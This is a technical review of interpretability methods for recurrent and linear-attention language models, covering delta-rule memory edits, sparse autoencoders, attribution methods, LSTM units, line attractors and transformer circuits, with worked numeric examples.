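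DeltaNet spread slowly because nobody had a fast way to train it on long sequences. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) introduced one. It uses the fact that a product of matrices of the form I − β k kᵀ equals the identity minus a sum of outer products, one per token. A processor can therefore handle a whole chunk of tokens without storing a full matrix for each.

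Newer versions use finer-grained gates. Kimi Delta Attention gives each coordinate of the key its own decay rate. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) also sets the strengths of erasing and writing separately, whereas β had controlled both. When Cerruti and colleagues compared 350-million-parameter models, Kimi Delta Attention reached the lowest loss.

For an analyst, the delta rule has a price. The eigenvalue measure of memory that Rickenbach's group used needs transition matrices that are all diagonal in the same basis. Two delta-rule matrices share a basis only if their keys are parallel or at right angles, so the measure fails for these layers. (The same property lets them compute things that Mamba can't.)

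### From an edit to a logit

Even so, the effect of a change to the memory is easy to follow within the layer. Suppose an analyst adds a matrix u wᵀ to the memory at one position, with u on the value side and w on the key side, and the model then reads the rest of the same text. The layer computes its later keys, values and gates from the layers below, which the edit can't reach. The edited and unedited runs therefore apply the same operations, and subtracting one from the other cancels every later write. The difference D between the two memories follows a simpler rule:

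D_t = α_t D_(t−1) (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ)

This is exact for an edit of any size, but not when the model generates its own text, because the edit can then change which tokens the layers below receive.

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, a single-author preprint, derives a formula for the logits from this rule. If w is at right angles to all the later keys, the erasing has no effect on the edit, and only the forget gates matter. After several steps the difference is G u wᵀ, where G is the product of the gates. Reading it with the query q gives G (w · q) u. If this vector went straight to the output, each token's logit would change by its inner product with the token's output embedding e, the row of numbers that the readout uses for that token:

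change in logit ≈ G × (w · q) × (u · e)

For example, ten forget gates of 0.9 multiply to G = 0.35. If the edit's match with the query is w · q = 0.8 and its match with the token is u · e = 2, the token's logit rises by 0.35 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.56. This multiplies the token's odds by 1.75 against any token whose logit stays the same.

The formula ignores how later keys erase part of the edit, which can greatly reduce its effect. For example, if w = (1, 0), q = (0.8, 0.6), and the last of the ten keys is (0.6, 0.8) with a write strength of 1, that key changes w to (0.64, −0.48). The dot product with q falls from 0.8 to 0.22, so the edit raises the logit by only 0.16. If the last key were w itself, it would erase the edit completely.

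A more serious problem is how the derivation simplifies what happens after the memory. The head's output passes through a normalisation, an output gate and a linear map, and then through all the later layers, which are nonlinear. Young replaces this path with a matrix of slopes, which is accurate only for small edits, and then assumes that the path only rescales u. The derivation also ignores the positions between the edit and the prediction, where the edit also changes the layer's output. Later layers can carry those changes forward.

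Young writes the memory with keys as rows but reads it as if values were rows. Keys and values both have 128 numbers, so the shapes don't reveal the mismatch. The formula follows if values are the rows, as above. For Kimi Delta Attention, it would need a separate product of gates for each coordinate of w.

### Sparse autoencoders for a memory

The formula gives the effect of an edit but not which edits are worth studying. Young uses a sparse autoencoder to find those. The method rests on the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. This works if only a few features are present at a time.

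A sparse autoencoder is a separate network meant to recover those directions. Its encoder takes internal values from the model and computes a coefficient for each direction in a large dictionary. In the common "TopK" version, the encoder keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the others to zero. The decoder multiplies each direction by its coefficient and adds up the results. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to bring this sum as close as possible to the original values.

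A small dictionary might contain (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) is 3 times the first item plus 4 times the second, but also 5 times the third. If k is 1, the autoencoder has to use the third.

An item "fires" wherever its coefficient isn't zero. The items have no labels, so analysts look at the passages where an item fires, guess what it stands for, and test the guess by changing its coefficient while the model runs. Many items may never fire, so training usually includes some way to revive them.

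Researchers mostly apply the method to activation vectors. One can also apply it to a 128-by-128 memory by flattening the matrix into a vector of 16,384 numbers, but the resulting items need not resemble anything the layer could write in one step. Young restricts each item to an outer product u wᵀ, which has the form of a single write and is specified by 256 numbers.

The main experiments used Qwen3.5-0.8B and 5,000 web texts of 1,024 tokens each. Each head had its own dictionary of 2,048 items, of which 32 could fire at once. In the head Young studied most closely, only 316 items were in use on held-out text. One fired at punctuation next to list numerals, and another at pieces of proper names the text had just introduced.

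### Replacing one write

In the replacement test, Young took a position where items fired, removed the layer's own write β v kᵀ and put in the item with the largest coefficient, scaled by that coefficient. Two other runs deleted the write or replaced it with a random outer product. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unmodified model's output probabilities, which is zero if nothing has changed. (Removing the write leaves the erasing in place, so deletion empties the key and puts nothing back.)

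| Layer | Positions | Divergence with the item | With the write deleted | With a random write | Item better than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 1,851 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1,500 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The divergences are medians. The item did better than deletion at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions. These figures come from one head per layer, but the other heads in layer 9 gave similar results, between 82.6% and 93.2%.

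This shows that the items carry information about the writes, but doing better than deletion is too weak a test to show that they are good substitutes. For a typical item in layer 9, the replacement still changed the model's most likely next token at about four positions in ten, compared with six or seven in ten for deletion. These effects are surprisingly large for one write in one head. They also seem hard to reconcile with another of Young's measurements, in which deleting the write at every position where a well-aligned item fired raised the loss on 20 passages by only 0.005 bits per token.

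The special shape of the items does not explain the result either. Young also trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the flattened memory and reduced its reconstruction to the nearest outer product. In layer 9, this method did better than deletion at 91.36% of positions, compared with 91.25% for WriteSAE. On Mamba-2, with items adapted to the form of its writes, WriteSAE scored higher, at 82.9% to 76.3%. WriteSAE scored 88.1% in a larger Mamba-2 test of 2,500 positions. On RWKV-7, which also erases as it writes, both methods scored just under 50%, no better than deletion.

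The test also failed on the larger Qwen3.5-4B, where the items did better than deletion in 48% of 600 cases, no better than chance. This happened even though the autoencoder reconstructed the memory more accurately than the one for the small model. Young suggests that training rewards rebuilding the accumulated memory, while passing the test requires items that match single writes, and that in larger models an autoencoder can do the first well without doing the second. If that is right, training longer won't help, and the autoencoder needs a different objective.

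Young measured the match between items and writes by their cosine, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Even the better-aligned group of items was only weakly aligned, with a median cosine of 0.262 in the 0.8B model, 0.152 in the 4B model and 0.085 in the 27B model.

Alignment poorly predicted the results of the replacement test. In the 0.8B model, items almost at right angles to the writes did better than deletion in 89.0% of cases, and well-aligned items did so in 91.4%. In a DeltaNet without a forget gate, the median cosine reached 0.997 for a handful of items, but the replacement succeeded only 48.3% of the time. Without fading, the sum of everything the layer has written dominates the memory, so an item can closely match the average write but carry little information about the current one.

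Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start also produced almost entirely different items. Fewer than 1% had a counterpart in the other run with a cosine above 0.9, although the numbers of well-aligned and poorly aligned items stayed similar. The item for list punctuation may therefore be a real pattern in the memory, but the dictionary can't be a list of the memory's parts, since another run would produce a different list.

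### Testing the formula and steering with it

Young reports that the logit formula explains a median of 98% of the variation in the measured changes (an R² of 0.98) across eight items of the 0.8B model. The median is the same in a larger test in the appendix, which uses 50 items with 500 prompts each.

In the main text, Young says that the formula has no fitted parameters. In the appendix, however, Young fits G to the measurements instead of computing it as the product of the forget gates, using a separate value for each combination of prompt, item and output token. These fitted values can compensate for overlapping keys, later layers and nearly everything else the formula leaves out. If the fit was done as described, the high R² shows little more than that the logit change grows in proportion to the edit. The R² is also high only for the most likely tokens, and falls to about 0.05 for the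 fiftieth-ranked token.

A test without fitting is a better check of the formula. Young chose a target token, computed the value direction that should raise its logit, and wrote that direction into the memory at one position. In 2,000 trials, the logit moved in the predicted direction 84.6% of the time, but the correlation between predicted and measured changes was only 0.16. So the formula usually gets the sign right but predicts the size poorly. On Mamba-2 and Qwen3.5-4B, its R² was slightly negative, meaning its predictions were worse than always guessing the average change.

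To steer generation, Young wrote the computed direction at three consecutive positions, at three times the strength of the layer's own write, and let the model produce 20 tokens. Targets that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th appeared in all 300 continuations, up from 33.3%. Targets in the three other groups, which were out of context and began much further down the ranking, never appeared. Over all 1,200 trials, the rate rose from 8.3% to 25.0%. The trials came from only 30 prompts, and as the strength increased, the success rate in the first group went from exactly one third to two thirds to all of the trials. This suggests that large blocks of trials had the same outcome and that there were far fewer than 300 independent cases. The same edit had no effect on Mamba-2 in 3,600 trials.

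Removing an item's contribution had a measurable but unimportant effect. Across 150 positions, it lowered the log-probability of the token the item favoured most by a median of 0.116, but that token ranked only about 68,000th before the removal.

One edit did work on the 4B model. Strengthening items that fire at sentence boundaries reduced the number of line breaks per 400 tokens from 16.8 to 11.2 over 40 prompts, while strengthening random items raised it to 19.0. Young picked the best of four strengths after seeing the results, but the effect remains after correcting for this choice. A similar edit using items for proper nouns in another head did not change the number of capitalised words.

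### Passing credit back to the prompt

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each token of a prompt raised or lowered the probability of a given response. The method runs the model twice on the same response, once with the original prompt and once with the tokens under study replaced by an end-of-sequence marker. It then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among those tokens. A token's share is positive if it made the response more likely and negative if it made the response less likely.

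The division works backwards from the output, like backpropagation, but uses slopes between the two runs instead of ordinary gradients. If a function's input goes from 1 to 3 and its output from 2 to 8, the slope is 3, regardless of the curve's shape between those points. Multiplying this slope by the change in input gives the exact change in output, whereas an ordinary gradient generally gives only an approximation.

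Products need a further rule, because both factors can change. Suppose a value goes from 1 to 3 while its gate goes from 0.4 to 0.6, so their product rises from 0.4 to 1.8. DeltaTrace multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the other. The value is credited with 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 and the gate with 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which add up to the full change of 1.4. MambaLRP would hold the gate constant and give it no credit.

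In a Gated DeltaNet layer, the calculation runs backward from the last position, keeping a matrix of slopes for the memory. At each position it adds the slopes from that position's readout, then passes the total back through the memory update to the previous memory, the key, the value and both gates. Liang and colleagues do this calculation twice and average the results, first with the original run supplying the multipliers for changes in the memory, then with the roles of the two runs exchanged. A token can therefore get credit for changing how much the layer erased or forgot, as well as for what it wrote.

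They tested the method on 1,243 examples from 13 tasks, using the attention-only Qwen3-8B and the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B. On the attention-only model, they compared it with six other methods, and it had the best score on 10 of the 13 tasks in a deletion test. On the hybrid model, they compared it only with FlashTrace, a method for tracing long responses back to their sources. The table gives some of the hybrid model's results. "Evidence found" is the share of the annotated evidence that appears among the highest-ranked tokens. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, it is instead the share of questions for which the method found all the supporting facts. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the response's score as the evaluators mask tokens, starting with the highest-ranked, so lower is better.

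| Task | Evidence found: FlashTrace | Evidence found: DeltaTrace | Deletion score: FlashTrace | Deletion score: DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up 2 keys | 52.9% | 71.9% | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| Look up 8 keys | 10.7% | 14.6% | 0.370 | 0.403 |
| Follow a variable through 10 assignments | 81.9% | 94.2% | 0.154 | 0.156 |
| HotpotQA | 58.3% | 95.8% | 0.215 | 0.147 |
| Mathematics problems | – | – | 0.378 | 0.264 |

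DeltaTrace found more of the evidence than FlashTrace on every task that had annotations. It had the better deletion score on 9 of the 13 tasks, but FlashTrace scored better on all three versions of the task with several keys. On a second deletion measure, which also accounts for the sizes of the shares, DeltaTrace scored better on 12 tasks.

The evidence results are more convincing than the deletion test, although HotpotQA had only 48 questions. The deletion test favours DeltaTrace somewhat, because it masks tokens with the same marker and scores the same response that the method uses to define its shares. Credit in the hybrid model also passes through ordinary attention layers, so these scores don't show how well the rule for the memory works by itself. A comparison with a version that freezes the keys and gates of the Gated DeltaNet layers would show how much of the gain comes from tracing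 them.

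## The case for reading gated recurrent networks as they are

All the networks examined so far have a linear recurrence, whether their designers wanted transparency or speed. LSTMs and GRUs have a nonlinear recurrence, which allows more complex behaviour, but they can still be worth studying because training often leaves them doing something much simpler. If an analyst can find and describe that simpler behaviour, there is no need to redesign the network or give up performance first.

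Nonlinearity helps interpretation in one way. An ISAN works equally well in any basis, while the gates and tanh functions of an LSTM tie it to the coordinates it was trained in. A single coordinate can therefore have a specific role, and its gates show when the network writes, keeps and uses it.

Most of the evidence dates from 2015 to 2021. Transformers have since replaced LSTMs in language modelling, so these results are outdated as a guide to current language models. They are still relevant to whether a nonlinear recurrence has to be opaque.

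### Several exact breakdowns of one output

An ISAN's contributions are exact because its matrices depend only on the characters. One can unroll an LSTM's cell in much the same way:

c_T = i_T ⊙ g_T + f_T ⊙ i_(T−1) ⊙ g_(T−1) + f_T ⊙ f_(T−1) ⊙ i_(T−2) ⊙ g_(T−2) + …

The sum is correct, but the gates and candidates in it also depend on the previous hidden state. The term for "good" may differ after "very" and after "not", so it partly reflects the earlier word. The cell state then passes through a tanh, and there are many ways to divide the tanh of a sum among its terms.

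*Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks* (Murdoch and Szlam, 2017) gives two exact ways to divide the same output among the words. Suppose the cell is a single number, c, that starts at 0, and the output gate is 1. The first word raises c to 1. At the second word, the forget gate halves c to 0.5 and the network adds another 0.5, so c ends at 1 and the output is tanh(1), or 0.76. The first method credits each word with the change in tanh(c) when the network read it. The second takes what is left of each word's term at the end, adds these remainders in reading order, and credits each word with the change in tanh of the running total. A third option is to average the credits over both orders of adding the remainders.

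| Division | First word | Second word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in tanh(c) | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| What is left, in reading order | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| What is left, averaged over both orders | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.76 |

Murdoch and Szlam preferred the version of the scores that accounts for forgetting, because the other marked too many irrelevant words as important. To test the scores, they collected phrases that consistently scored high for one class and built a classifier that searches a review for these phrases, starting with the strongest. On Yelp reviews, the classifier was right 86.5% of the time with their preferred scores and 81.2% with the others, while the LSTM reached 95.3%. On single sentences from film reviews, their preferred scores did slightly worse than the others, 76.2% against 77.4%, and the LSTM reached 87.3%. The phrases capture much of what the LSTM does, but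 they miss cases such as a negative review that mentions a film's "witty dialogue".

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, tried to separate a phrase's own effect from its effect in combination with its context. Suppose the phrase contributes 0.3 to an input gate and the context 0.4, while the phrase contributes 0.5 to the candidate and the context −0.2. The gate is then 0.7 and the candidate 0.3, so the network writes their product, 0.21. Expanding the product gives 0.15 from the phrase alone, −0.08 from the context alone and 0.14 from the two mixed terms. Their method, contextual decomposition, assigns 0.15 to the phrase and keeps the rest in a separate total. It first has to split each gate into these contributions, and since they have no natural order, it averages over all orders, as in the last row of the table.

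In the phrase "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Four other methods rated "favorite" as neutral or negative. Murdoch, Liu and Yu also measured negation by taking the score of a whole phrase and subtracting the separate scores of the negation word and the words it negates. The remainder clearly separated phrases like "isn't a bad film" from phrases like "isn't very interesting", which is good evidence that the LSTM had learned to negate rather than just add up the sentiment of words.

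The other methods weren't necessarily wrong about "favorite", though. One of them replaces the word with zeros and measures the change in the prediction. This gives the word's effect on the LSTM's state after "used to be my", where it may well make the review more negative. Contextual decomposition instead estimates the phrase's contribution in isolation. The LSTM's equations don't single out either measure as the word's true contribution. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) adds that the phrase's share only approximates its effect on the prediction, and that dividing credit between the phrase and its interactions is another source of error.

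### Units with identifiable jobs

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained character-level LSTMs on *War and Peace* and the Linux kernel source code and examined individual cells. One cell's value started high on each line and decayed until the line break. Other cells were active inside quotation marks, comments or the condition of an "if" statement. The quotation cell kept track of a quotation for about 230 characters, although training had passed gradients back through only 100.

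Some forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, which Karpathy and his co-authors describe as nearly perfect memory. That threshold is loose, because a gate of 0.9 leaves only 12% of a value after 20 characters, while 0.99 leaves 82%. Most cells had no obvious meaning. The group didn't switch off the cells it had identified, so we don't know whether the network relied on the quotation cell to close a quotation.

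In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) ran this kind of test on subject–verb agreement, the task on which the corrected unitary network did worse than an LSTM. Their model had 1,300 units in two layers and was trained only to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. They set one unit at a time to zero and checked whether the model still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. Two units stood out for their effect on accuracy. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a dash where it fell by less than 10%.

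| Sentences | Intact | Unit 988 off | Unit 776 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | 54.2 | – |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | – | 48.0 |
| Mixed sentences from Wikipedia | 93.9 | – | 75.3 |

Unit 988 stores grammatical number for singular subjects, and unit 776 stores it for plural ones. At "boys", unit 776 clears its cell and writes the new value. While the model processes "near the car", the unit's forget gate stays close to 1 and its input gate close to 0, so "car" can't overwrite the stored value. The output gate opens just before the verb.

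Lakretz and colleagues also found a unit that seems to control these gates. Unit 1150 stays active from the subject to the verb, even across a relative clause with its own verb, and then its activity drops sharply. It has strong positive connections to the forget gates of both number units and strong negative connections to their input gates, so while it is active, a number unit's update is close to c_t = c_(t−1), which is a linear recurrence with an eigenvalue of 1.

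Ten other units encode the number of the most recent noun. They help with easy sentences, which explains why switching off a long-range unit does no harm there.

Someone who knows this mechanism can predict where it will fail. With one unit for singular and one for plural, the model cannot store the number of a second subject. In "The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers", it should get the outer verb, "know", right and have trouble with the inner verb, "watches". *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) first found similarly sparse mechanisms for number and gender in an Italian LSTM and then confirmed the prediction. The model did worse than chance on the inner verb. Human readers also made more mistakes on the inner verb than on the outer one, but stayed above chance.

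This is the best result for the third position. It explains how an LSTM trained on real text does a task, as the delay line explained the ISAN's bracket network. But it covers only grammatical agreement, and nobody has yet fully described the units that track the latest noun. Linzen and Baroni (2020), in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, also review evidence that LSTMs use shortcuts, such as giving too much weight to the first noun of a sentence.

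### Matrices that hold near a fixed point

A network may spread a computation over so many units that you can't identify it by looking at any single one. In 2013 Sussillo and Barak proposed a method that describes the whole state. It starts by finding fixed points, which are states that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant, usually at zero. The method also uses slow points, where the state hardly moves. Near either kind of point, even a nonlinear update is nearly linear, so a matrix can describe how small deviations from the point change. This matrix is the Jacobian, whose entry (i, j) is the rate at which number i of the new state changes with number j of the old one.

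The update h_t = tanh(2 h_(t−1)) shows the idea when the state is a single number. Its fixed points are 0 and about ±0.957. At a fixed point h*, the slope of the update is 2(1 − h*²), which is 2 at 0 and about 0.17 at ±0.957. A small deviation from 0 therefore doubles at each step, while a small deviation from ±0.957 shrinks to about a sixth of its size. Starting from 0.01, the state goes to 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.31, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.92, and settles at 0.957. Starting from −0.01, it settles at −0.957.

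This network stores one bit, the sign of its starting state, and corrects small errors in that state. No update of the form h → ah + b can do the same, because it can't have two separate resting points that both attract nearby states. States near 0 move away because the slope there is above 1, and states near ±0.957 stay close because the slope there is well below 1.

The slopes at the fixed points give inaccurate predictions away from those points. The linear rule around 0 doubles the state at each step, so it takes 0.01 to 2.56 in eight steps, but the true state is then 0.92. From 0.5, the rule around 0 gives a next state of 1.00 and the rule around 0.957 gives 0.88, but the network moves to 0.76.

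The same example shows why an input has no fixed contribution. With the update tanh(2 h_(t−1) + x_t), a single input of −2.5 pushes the state from 0.957 past zero, and the state then settles at −0.957. If the state is already at −0.957 when the input arrives, the input makes no lasting difference.

Analysts can't solve by hand for the fixed points of a network with hundreds of units, so they start from states that the network visits on real data and adjust them by gradient descent until one update of the network hardly changes them. The Hartman-Grobman theorem supports this method by guaranteeing that the nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation near a fixed point where no eigenvalue of the Jacobian has an absolute value of exactly 1.

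### Sentiment as a position on a line

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden state. The network had about 500 approximate fixed points, or resting points, close to a single curve. This arrangement is called a line attractor. Words like "amazing" push the state one way along the curve, words like "horrible" push it the other way, and neutral words hardly move it. The readout depends on the state's position along the curve. LSTMs, GRUs and two simpler kinds of network all developed line attractors on three sets of reviews.

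Near a fixed point, the effect of a word that the network read k steps ago is approximately

J^k B x

where x is the word's vector, B is the matrix of slopes for the input and J is the Jacobian for the state. The effects of different words simply add up, as in a linear recurrence with one fixed matrix. The eigenvalues of J again give the length of the memory. In the Yelp network, the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two of about 100. A review averages around 175 words. By its end, the slowest direction keeps roughly 84% of what the first word contributed, and the next two keep about 17%.

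This is a very simple account of an LSTM, but the task makes a simple account easier to find. If the slowest eigenvalue is 1 and the matrices never change, neither the order of the words nor their context matters, and the network keeps a running tally of sentiment. A tally does nearly as well as an LSTM on this task. In the experiments of Murdoch, Liu and Yu, a model that only added up word vectors classified 83.2% of film-review sentences correctly, compared with 87.2% for their LSTM. The linear account explains what the two models share, which leaves out negation, a large part of the reason to use an LSTM.

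*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied this problem by training a GRU on an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the sentiment of the next four. The trained GRU again had a line attractor, and each modifier moved the state off the line in directions that decayed within a few steps. One pair of matrices can't describe this, because J^k B x gives "good" the same effect after "not" as anywhere else. B has to be different at the displaced state.

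Researchers have since turned mostly to transformers and linear recurrences, but recent work on gated networks builds on this older account. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), which is about identifying what a user wants from a request, describes how the account extends beyond two classes. With N classes, the resting points form a shape with N − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three classes. The network still accumulates evidence, but for several alternatives at once.

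### Choosing among the local matrices

A network with many fixed points has many local matrices, and the method gives no rule for choosing which one applies to a given state. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, point out that errors also build up if one runs the linear version for many steps. Earlier studies had avoided this by predicting only one step ahead from the network's true state. Maheswaranathan's group did the same, so their small errors don't show that the linear version could replace the LSTM over a whole review. Line attractors also technically fall outside the theorem, which excludes eigenvalues of 1, but this seems to have caused little trouble in practice.

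Smith and his co-authors trained a second, switching linear model together with the nonlinear network. With zero as the reference input, it updates its own state a_t as follows:

a_t − e_t = J(e_t) (a_(t−1) − e_t) + B(e_t) x_t

A small auxiliary network computes the point e_t from the previous state a_(t−1), and J and B are the derivatives of the nonlinear network at that point. Training penalises task errors by both the nonlinear network and its linear approximation, points e_t that are not close to fixed points, and differences between the two models' states.

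One test of the switching model used a GRU with 100 units that had to remember the last nonzero signal, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. The trained system had eight fixed points, one for each combination of the three signals. The switching model had much less error over whole sequences than the standard method had over single steps.

This has a drawback for the third position. The extra penalties change the GRU as it trains, so Smith's group has built in some transparency rather than reading the network as it is. The matrices also depend on the state, so an analyst can't multiply them together in advance for a given string, which is possible with an ISAN.

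For some networks, no approximation is necessary. *A Max-Affine Spline Perspective of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Baraniuk, Wang and Balestriero) proves that a recurrent network is piecewise affine if its nonlinear function is convex and made of straight segments, like the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For any given input, such a network applies one exact affine map. But the map for one text may not apply to the next, because each unit can be on or off at each step, and 100 units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations per step. The result doesn't cover LSTMs and GRUs, because their nonlinear functions are curved.

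Cantrell (2018), in *The emergent algebraic structure of RNNs and embeddings in NLP*, looked for a structure that would hold everywhere in the state space. Cantrell reports that words act much like rotations in a small GRU trained to identify which of ten accounts posted a tweet, in that each word has an inverse and a single word can have the same effect as two. The search allowed any vector as a "word", so the inverses and combined words need not exist in the vocabulary. Cantrell then proposed representing words as orthogonal matrices, as Bernardy and Lappin later did.

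### Tokens stored by size

Much post hoc analysis assumes that a network stores each piece of information along its own direction in the state. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a counterexample in GRUs that read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them. The smallest networks encode a token's position by the size of its vector.

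For example, suppose token A has the vector (1, 0) and token B has (0, 1), and the network scales successive positions by 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A B A is then stored as

(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

The largest entry shows that the first token is A. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0.1), so the second token is B, and subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves the final A. The network can do this because it receives each token it has produced as its next input. Csordás and colleagues compare this process to peeling an onion. No fixed direction gives the second token, just as multiplying a number by a constant cannot pick out its second digit.

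The gates of a small GRU closed gradually as it read the sequence, while those of a large one shut off different units at different times. To test what this meant, the researchers edited the stored state in a way that should change one or more tokens, then checked whether the GRU repeated the altered sequence. The table shows the percentage of attempts that worked.

| Assumed form of storage | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
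|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Separate directions for each pair of neighbours | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Same directions, different sizes | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

All these GRUs repeated at least 95% of ordinary sequences correctly, so a failure to learn the task doesn't explain the failures in the first two rows. Giving each of 30 possible tokens its own direction in each of nine positions would take 270 directions, but a state of 64 numbers has at most 64 independent directions. In the 64-unit GRUs, neither a linear readout nor a small nonlinear network could recover the whole sequence from the state at once, but readouts that removed the tokens one by one could.

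The last row is less conclusive for large networks. Changes based on size also work there, although these networks clearly have a separate direction for each position. The group suggests that the learned scales can imitate gates that close one after another. A successful change of this kind therefore doesn't prove that a network stores tokens by size. For the small networks, the argument also depends on the alternatives failing.

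Csordás and colleagues found this coding only in small GRUs, on a task that suits it because the network must reproduce the tokens in order. They suspect it could also occur in transformers and state space models, but didn't test this. Making the recurrence linear doesn't rule this coding out. The stored state in the example is a sum with one term per token, and a linear recurrence that multiplied its state by 0.1 before adding each new token would produce a similar sum, with the largest term for the latest token.

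## The case for reading transformers by freezing attention

A transformer has no transition matrix to read, because it keeps every earlier token available instead of compressing the text into a state. But most of its arithmetic is still matrix multiplication. An analyst can run it on a text, record the attention weights and a few other quantities, and treat those numbers as constants. This step, called freezing, makes the rest of the computation linear. The analyst can then calculate exact contributions to the output in the architecture behind most large language models.

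### Where to look and what to copy

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out what can be learned by freezing attention in toy transformers with at most two layers. They left out the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. These layers normally alternate with attention layers and hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters.

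Each position in a transformer has a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, every layer adds its output to it, and the readout turns the final vector into logits. An attention layer consists of several heads that work independently. At position i, a head adds

Σ_j A(i, j) W_O W_V x_j

where x_j is the residual stream at position j, W_V computes the value, W_O writes the result back into the residual stream, and A(i, j) is the attention weight. The weights come from a softmax over the scores x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j, where W_Q and W_K compute the query and the key. A head therefore has four matrices, but they matter only through two products. W_Qᵀ W_K determines where the head looks, and W_O W_V determines what it copies from there. Once A is frozen, the head's output is linear in x.

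In a one-layer model, both products can be turned into tables about tokens. Multiplying W_O W_V by the embedding matrix on one side and the readout on the other gives a table of how attending to each token changes the logit of each possible next token. This table is the same for every text and doesn't depend on the basis chosen for the residual stream. A second table gives the attention score from each token to each other token. The only other part of the model is the direct path from the current token to the logits, which resembles bigram statistics, as R b[x] did in the ISAN.

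These tables also explain some odd mistakes. Suppose a head has learned the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", and copying "keep" adds 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to that of "bay". If "in" attends to "keep" with a weight of 0.6, the head adds 2.4 to the logit of "mind" but also 1.8 to that of "bay". What the head copies from "keep" can't depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at", so it also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in trained models.

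With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to keep in mind, so the group looked for summaries. A positive eigenvalue of the copying table means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits, and by this measure 10 of 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly copied tokens. They consider the measure imperfect because a table with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logit of a token that the head copies.

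### Paths through two layers

In a two-layer model, the second layer also reads what the first layer wrote. Suppose a text has two tokens, each layer has one head, and the residual stream is a single number that starts at 3 for token 1 and 1 for token 2. The first layer's head doubles the values it copies, and the second layer's head copies values unchanged. At position 1, each head can attend only to position 1. At position 2, the first head gives each position a weight of 0.5, while the second gives 0.8 to position 1 and 0.2 to position 2.

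After the first layer, the two numbers are 9 and 5. The second layer adds 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2 to the 5 at position 2, which gives an output of 13.2. Multiplying out the layers splits this output into contributions from four paths.

| Path to the output at position 2 | From token 1 | From token 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First head only | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Second head only | 2.4 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
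| First head, then second | 5.4 | 0.2 | 5.6 |
| All paths | 10.8 | 2.4 | 13.2 |

If token 1 started at 4 instead of 3, the frozen model would give 16.8. The real model would also recompute its attention weights, so its output could be quite different.

The path through both heads acts like an extra head whose attention pattern is the product of their patterns. In the trained two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, removing all such paths had little effect on the loss. The first layer helped mainly by changing which positions the second layer attended to.

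For example, a text might mention "Aunt Sally" and later repeat "Aunt". A first-layer head attends to the previous token, so at the position of "Sally" it adds the information that "Aunt" came before. A second-layer head uses this information in its keys. At the second "Aunt", its query matches the key at "Sally", and it copies "Sally" as the prediction. Elhage and colleagues call the second head an induction head. These heads also worked on repeated strings of random tokens, where word statistics don't help.

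The most interesting algorithm in this model is in the attention pattern, which freezing leaves unexplained. The group could still explain it by also expanding the pre-softmax attention scores into paths. But each score depends on two positions, so this expansion needs a term for every pairing of a query-side path with a key-side path.

### Replacing the feed-forward layers

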